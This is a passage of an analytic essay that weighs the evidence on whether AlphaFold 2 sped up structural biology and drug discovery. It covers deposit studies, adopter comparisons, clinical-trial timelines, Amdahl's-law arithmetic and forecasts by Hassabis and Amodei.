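Sun and colleagues looked for a similar shift among experimenters. They grouped proteins that share at least 70% of their sequence and called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from its group before the preceding year. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in proteins with a high pLDDT (AlphaFold's confidence score) and in papers that cite AlphaFold.

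Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They compared 530,495 proteins by the share of each that AlphaFold 2 predicts with a pLDDT confidence score of at least 70. Full coverage, compared with none, was associated with a 41% higher rate of structure deposits after the release, and a 64% higher rate of further deposits on proteins that already had a structure. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the ones researchers produced tended to be close to solved relatives. Structures showing new conformations or bound molecules became more common, while new folds became rarer. This shift fits the limits of AlphaFold 2, since researchers were spending more of their effort on what it can't supply.

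The 41% estimate is consistent with Hill and Stein's finding that the total stayed flat, because it compares well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, after adjusting for other differences between them. Very few proteins have no coverage at all, and the gap between the top and bottom quarters was only 14%. In the unadjusted counts, deposits rose most for proteins with low coverage, partly because better microscopes had made large proteins and proteins embedded in membranes easier to study.

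The disagreement over novel proteins is harder to settle. Some of it may come from definitions, because a protein can be novel by the 70% rule and still have a relative with a solved structure. But among proteins with confident predictions, Sun and colleagues find a shift towards novelty, while Mohnen and Gans find no rise in first structures. Both results have weaknesses. Sun and colleagues measure novelty against an extrapolated straight line, and they acknowledge that laboratories were reopening after the pandemic at the same time. Mohnen and Gans also found a decline in first structures when they ran their test with a fake release date in 2016, so part of that trend began before AlphaFold 2. The evidence that biologists in general paid more attention to unsolved proteins is firmer, because Sun and colleagues also found this using a different set of papers and a separate comparison group.

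### What adopters gained

The most favourable figures come from comparing researchers who use AlphaFold 2 with those who don't. The Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, was commissioned to assess AlphaFold 2's impact and had support from Google DeepMind. According to the project's web page, *Impacts of AI in Science*, the group kept full control of the methods and analysis. In the resulting report, *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that researchers building on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists, but published only 2.5% more papers.

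Even if AlphaFold 2 caused the entire difference in structures, it would have raised the field's total output by much less than 47%. Suppose adopters deposit 25 of every 100 new structures. Without a 47% boost, they would have deposited 17, and the total would have been 92. The boost would then have raised the total by about 9%, which could be hard to detect in deposit counts that fluctuate every quarter.

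The true effect is probably smaller than that, because researchers who adopt a new tool are not a random sample. Hill and Stein cite a 2026 working paper by Zhengyi Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to take up AlphaFold 2. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched adopters with similar researchers who had not adopted it, but they say they can't fully separate the tool's effect from the kind of person who uses it. They also found that researchers who built on other recent advances in structural biology mostly had similar gains in publications, so some of the gain may come from energetic researchers who try new methods early.

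Laboratories that use AlphaFold 2 can also gain at the expense of others, because laboratories compete for grants, staff and time on shared X-ray and microscope facilities. If the tool helps one group get more of these, that group's output rises while another's falls, and researchers who compare the two will count the difference as a benefit of the tool.

The report also defines "adopter" loosely. It relies on citations, and about a third of the papers that directly cite AlphaFold 2 do so for background rather than method. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson themselves say the measure indicates exposure to the technology, not steady use.

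### Early drug research

Before chemists develop a drug, they test many small molecules to see which ones affect the target protein. ChEMBL, a public database, collects the results of these tests, mainly from published papers. Hill and Stein repeated their comparison using these results instead of papers and found no significant shift towards previously unsolved proteins.

That is weaker evidence than it may sound. The coefficient was 0.021 with a standard error of 0.137, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. An increase as large as the one in basic research is well within that range. The data are thin because only about 1% of the proteins in the sample have any ChEMBL record, and companies leave much of their testing unpublished. If drug firms had moved quickly to proteins whose structures AlphaFold 2 predicted, ChEMBL might not show it.

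According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, the later draft of the paper reports no significant change in medical patents until 2025, and then a 5 to 10% rise in those that mention previously unsolved proteins. For comparison, discovering a link between a gene and a disease has more than doubled patent applications within four or five years.

One obvious explanation is that too little time has passed. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists must first work out what these proteins do in disease. That work has picked up. By 2024, papers on disease were among the categories that had grown by 60 to 100% for unsolved proteins relative to solved ones.

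AlphaFold's developer, Google DeepMind (2025), says that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research aims at understanding disease. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, who classified papers by the standard index of medical subjects, put the share at 9.4% for papers that cite AlphaFold 2 directly and 14.8% for those linked to it through other papers, compared with about 24% for structural biology in general. The definitions presumably differ, but their figures give no reason to think that AlphaFold research is unusually focused on disease.

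### Clinical trials

Getting from a target to an approved drug usually takes 10 to 15 years, so no drug that began with the 2021 predictions could be expected on the market yet. A first clinical trial is a more reasonable test, and Isomorphic Labs made that its goal. Hassabis, who runs the company, originally expected trials to begin by the end of 2025. The date then moved to the end of 2026, and Hassabis later said he "misspoke". In its funding statement of November 2026, the company still described itself as moving towards trials.

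A one-year delay is common in drug development, and little can be inferred from it about the quality of Isomorphic's molecules. But because of the delay, Isomorphic has no clinical results to offer as evidence that AlphaFold speeds up medicine. Some online reports credit the company with trials it hasn't announced, or with drugs that belong to Insilico Medicine, a separate company.

Insilico's drug rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs, entered a Phase 3 trial in September 2026. This is a notable result for AI in drug discovery, but AlphaFold 2 contributed little to it. Insilico used its own AI systems to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. It had selected the compound for preclinical development by early 2021, months before DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and predictions, and crystallographers had already determined the structure of the relevant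 part of TNIK by experiment.

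## Arguments from AlphaFold to faster science

AlphaFold 2 has little to show in medicine so far, yet people who expect AI to speed up science enormously still use it as a favourite example. They seldom lay out the argument in full, but it runs roughly like this:

1. AI suddenly solved a problem that had resisted decades of work.
2. That problem was holding back much other research.
3. AI can solve other research problems in the same way, or more general AI can.
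4. So research will speed up sharply.

The claim that AlphaFold 2 suddenly solved structure prediction is fair for single protein chains. Most of the disagreement is about how much the lack of structures held back other research and how many other problems AI can solve.

### The forecasts

Andrei Lupas, an evolutionary biologist who assessed the CASP14 predictions, made an early and much-quoted forecast that AlphaFold would change medicine, research and bioengineering. "It will change everything," he said in *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, Scientific American's reprint of a November 2020 Nature news report. His laboratory had spent a decade trying to turn X-ray data from a bacterial protein into a structure, and AlphaFold's model produced one in half an hour. That is a large gain, but the team had already collected the data, so AlphaFold removed the last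 obstacle in a well-advanced project. Lupas also expected biology to involve "more thinking and less pipetting", but structural biologists, at least, have kept up their experiments.

Hassabis argues by analogy. In a March 2025 talk, reported in the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, he said that AI had cut the work of finding a protein structure from years to minutes, and asked why it couldn't also cut drug development from an average of ten years to months, or one day weeks. A month later, in CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he said the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025) reports that he hopes for drug discovery in months "in the next couple of years", and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying it could become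 "1,000 times more efficient".

These statements confuse drug discovery with the whole process of getting a drug approved. That process takes ten years, including clinical trials. Discovery comes before the trials and is the part that programs like AlphaFold can help with. A company could find a promising molecule in a month and still need years to learn whether it works in patients.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He puts less weight on AlphaFold than Hassabis does, calling it a proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain".

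Amodei's main argument is historical. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the discoveries could have been made sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei infers that talent is the main constraint and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. He doubts that 100 times is possible, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The CRISPR example benefits from hindsight, since nobody in the 1980s knew which odd feature of bacteria would matter. But his argument doesn't depend on what AlphaFold did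 for biology, so AlphaFold's record can't refute it.

### How much time one faster step saves

Hassabis calls protein folding a "root node" problem, one whose solution opens up whole new branches of research. Economists reply that research has many steps, and the slow ones limit the gain from speeding up any other. The simplest version of this reply is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. Suppose one step takes a share s of a project's time, and AI makes that step k times faster. The rest of the project still takes 1 − s, and the AI step now takes s/k, so

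speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The table gives the speed-up of the whole project for some illustrative values.

| Share of project time (s) | Step 10 times faster | Step 1,000 times faster | Step instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.91 | 10.00 |

Speeding up a step can't save more time than the step originally took, so past a certain point, making it faster hardly shortens the project. To get a drug from first idea to approval in one year instead of ten, AI would have to speed up steps that now take at least 90% of the time, including most of the clinical testing.

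The formula also helps interpret the survey figures on structural biologists, who apparently used to spend 47% of their laboratory time determining structures and now spend 40%. If the rest of each project took as long as before, the time spent on structures fell by about a quarter, and the whole project became about 1.13 times faster. Even if AlphaFold had eliminated structure determination, projects would have become only about 1.9 times faster.

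The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) builds a fuller model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treating progress as a kind of average of the output at each research task. A huge gain at one task can greatly raise an ordinary average, but the weakest tasks dominate a harmonic mean, the average behind Amdahl's law. Earlier estimates by Jones and a co-author suggest that the typical field is close to the harmonic case, although those estimates came from differences between people, not machines.

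Jones's model gives larger gains than the simple formula because laboratories can move the money they save to the slow tasks. If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive, the simple formula, with s at one third, gives a speed-up of 1.5, while Jones's model gives 2.25. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, his figure drops to 1.44. A tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over roughly half of the tasks that human researchers now do, no matter how capable it was.

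Jones cites AlphaFold as a case where radical gains on a narrow set of tasks did little on their own to speed up drug design as a whole. He offers this as an illustration and doesn't measure the effect. Hill and Stein come closer to testing it. They conclude that missing structures probably were a bottleneck for basic research, because biologists turned towards previously unsolved proteins once predictions became available. But they found no comparable shift in early drug testing.

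One possible explanation is that the best drug targets already had experimental structures. Hill and Stein doubt this, citing an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%. The estimate doesn't rule this out, because a protein can have a known structure and no drug. It seems more likely that, as they also suggest, the slow step is now working out what these proteins do in disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. Clinical trials come after that, and Hill and Stein expect them to remain "a formidable bottleneck".

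The formula leaves out several things that favour AlphaFold. It compares projects that would have happened anyway, but Lupas's group might never have solved its protein without help. It also leaves out the benefit of choosing better targets. If better targets raised the share of drug candidates that succeed in trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, even if no trial ran faster. And AI may speed up several steps at once. If steps that make up 80% of a project all became 1,000 times faster, the whole project would be about five times faster. On the other hand, the formula assumes that steps happen one after another. Structural and functional research have often proceeded in parallel, in which case getting a structure faster may save no time.

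Modest speed-ups would still matter a great deal, though they would not end disease within a decade. Jones calculates that raising annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% would make people about 50 times richer in 150 years.

### Which other problems resemble protein structure

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis explains how DeepMind judges whether a problem suits current AI. The problem should have a vast number of possible solutions, a clear objective to optimise, and enough data or a good simulator to learn from. Protein structure met all these conditions. Experimenters had deposited about 150,000 structures, CASP supplied a trusted score, and most proteins had one main shape to check a prediction against. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) similarly qualifies its favourable findings, concluding that AI can enable progress on a bottleneck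 that has "a clear definition and existing data".

Weather forecasting fits well, because meteorologists have long records and learn within days whether a forecast was right. Theorem proving also fits well, because software can check each step. Materials design fits only partly, because an AI system can propose millions of crystals, but somebody has to make them and find a use for them.

AI also suits some stages of drug research better than others. The economist Alex Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides the process into stages, starting with the choice of a disease target and then of a way to act on it. Researchers then search for a molecule among some 10^60 possibilities. Oettl considers this kind of design work AI's "current sweet spot". For the earlier choices, AI has no archive of correct answers to learn from, and a company may discover only after years of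 trials that it chose badly.

Hassabis eventually wants to simulate a whole cell, starting with a pathway and then perhaps yeast, so that researchers can explore on a computer and use the laboratory mainly for confirmation. This would speed up many more steps than structure prediction did. It is also a much less well-defined problem, since a living cell has no single correct state to score a simulation against. Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science and says that current systems lack the creativity for it.

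AlphaFold is also a selected example. People discuss it because it succeeded, and, as Moult pointed out, DeepMind chose the problem partly because success would be easy to demonstrate. One such case shows that AI can solve a famous scientific problem, but not how often attempts succeed.

*Could AI slow science* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, lists failures of machine learning in research. The two had found that errors in its use affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Another group reviewed over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI and found no clinically useful tool among them. These figures show how much a conclusion about AI in science depends on the examples chosen, but they aren't a fair success rate for projects like AlphaFold, because few of the teams had DeepMind's resources or anything like CASP to expose their mistakes.

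### The case that AI could slow science

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even useful tools may not help science as a whole. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed level or slowed on the measures they review. They suspect that the growth in papers is part of the reason progress has not sped up. Scientists can read only so much, so they concentrate on work that is already famous, and they advance their careers by steadily publishing safe papers. If that is right, AI that makes papers easier to produce will make the problem worse. They compare using AI this way to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

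They also worry about prediction without understanding. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' movements accurately by adding more small circles to their orbits. Better predictions would not have led them to put the Sun at the centre. AI could similarly help scientists get good predictions out of a bad theory and so keep using it for longer.

AlphaFold fits this account only partly. It predicts a protein's structure without explaining how the chain folds, and it may have discouraged some people from studying folding. But biologists mostly want structures in order to study something else, and the prediction lets them start that work. AlphaFold also seems to have spread attention to neglected proteins, which is the opposite of the narrowing that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. They also admit that their measures of progress are imperfect. One widely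 used measure of how "disruptive" a paper is doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive.

After a reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that it discusses AI systems like the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders it criticises are forecasting very different ones. The same objection applies to most arguments from AlphaFold, whether hopeful or sceptical.

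### General AI agents

AlphaFold 2 does one task, whereas Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. In terms of the formula, AlphaFold made k very large for a small s, while a general agent would raise s. In Jones's model, too, automating more tasks matters more than becoming superb at a few, so he and Amodei disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Their disagreement is mainly about how much of research AI will take over, and how soon. AlphaFold 2 does little to settle that because it can only predict structures.

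Mathematics now offers better evidence. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

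This is strong evidence that AI can help solve famous problems without a purpose-built system like AlphaFold, but much weaker evidence about biology. Jones had already argued that AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics, because nearly all the work is thinking, but that experiments would hold progress back in drug development. Checking the Riemann proof took about a day and required no laboratory, whereas a drug has to be tested in patients over years.

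The proof also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about understanding, because mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

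To speed up medicine, general agents would also have to shorten the clinical stage. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Better drugs would need smaller trials, and he notes that regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months. This could plausibly save time, but it depends on AI finding much better drugs first. It would help less with treatments for ageing, whose effects take years to appear.

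### How long medicine should take

Defenders of the AlphaFold argument can also say that five years is too short to judge, since drugs that began with the 2021 predictions wouldn't normally be due before 2031. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, compares the forecasts of AI leaders to the "productivity paradox", the long period when computers spread through the economy with little visible effect on productivity. That comparison is a reason for patience as well as doubt, because American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s.

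But if drugs developed with AlphaFold take the usual 10 to 15 years, AlphaFold will not have made drug development faster, though it may have led to more or better drugs. Anyone who still expects a speed-up should predict that projects begun since 2021 will take less time than usual. Regulators approved the first drug targeting HIV-1 protease only six years after researchers published the protein's structure, which sets a demanding standard.

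If the claim about more or better drugs is right, researchers should see earlier signs of it. Over the next few years, chemists should test more molecules against previously unsolved proteins, relative to proteins whose structures were already known. Around 2030, the previously unsolved proteins should account for a growing share of new clinical trials. If the predictions also help companies choose better targets, a larger fraction of the resulting drugs should pass those trials. Comparing the two groups of proteins would help separate AlphaFold's effect from that of newer AI, which should benefit both groups. Hassabis's hope for discovery in months can be checked sooner, around the end of 2027, by measuring the time from choosing a target to selecting a molecule for trials.
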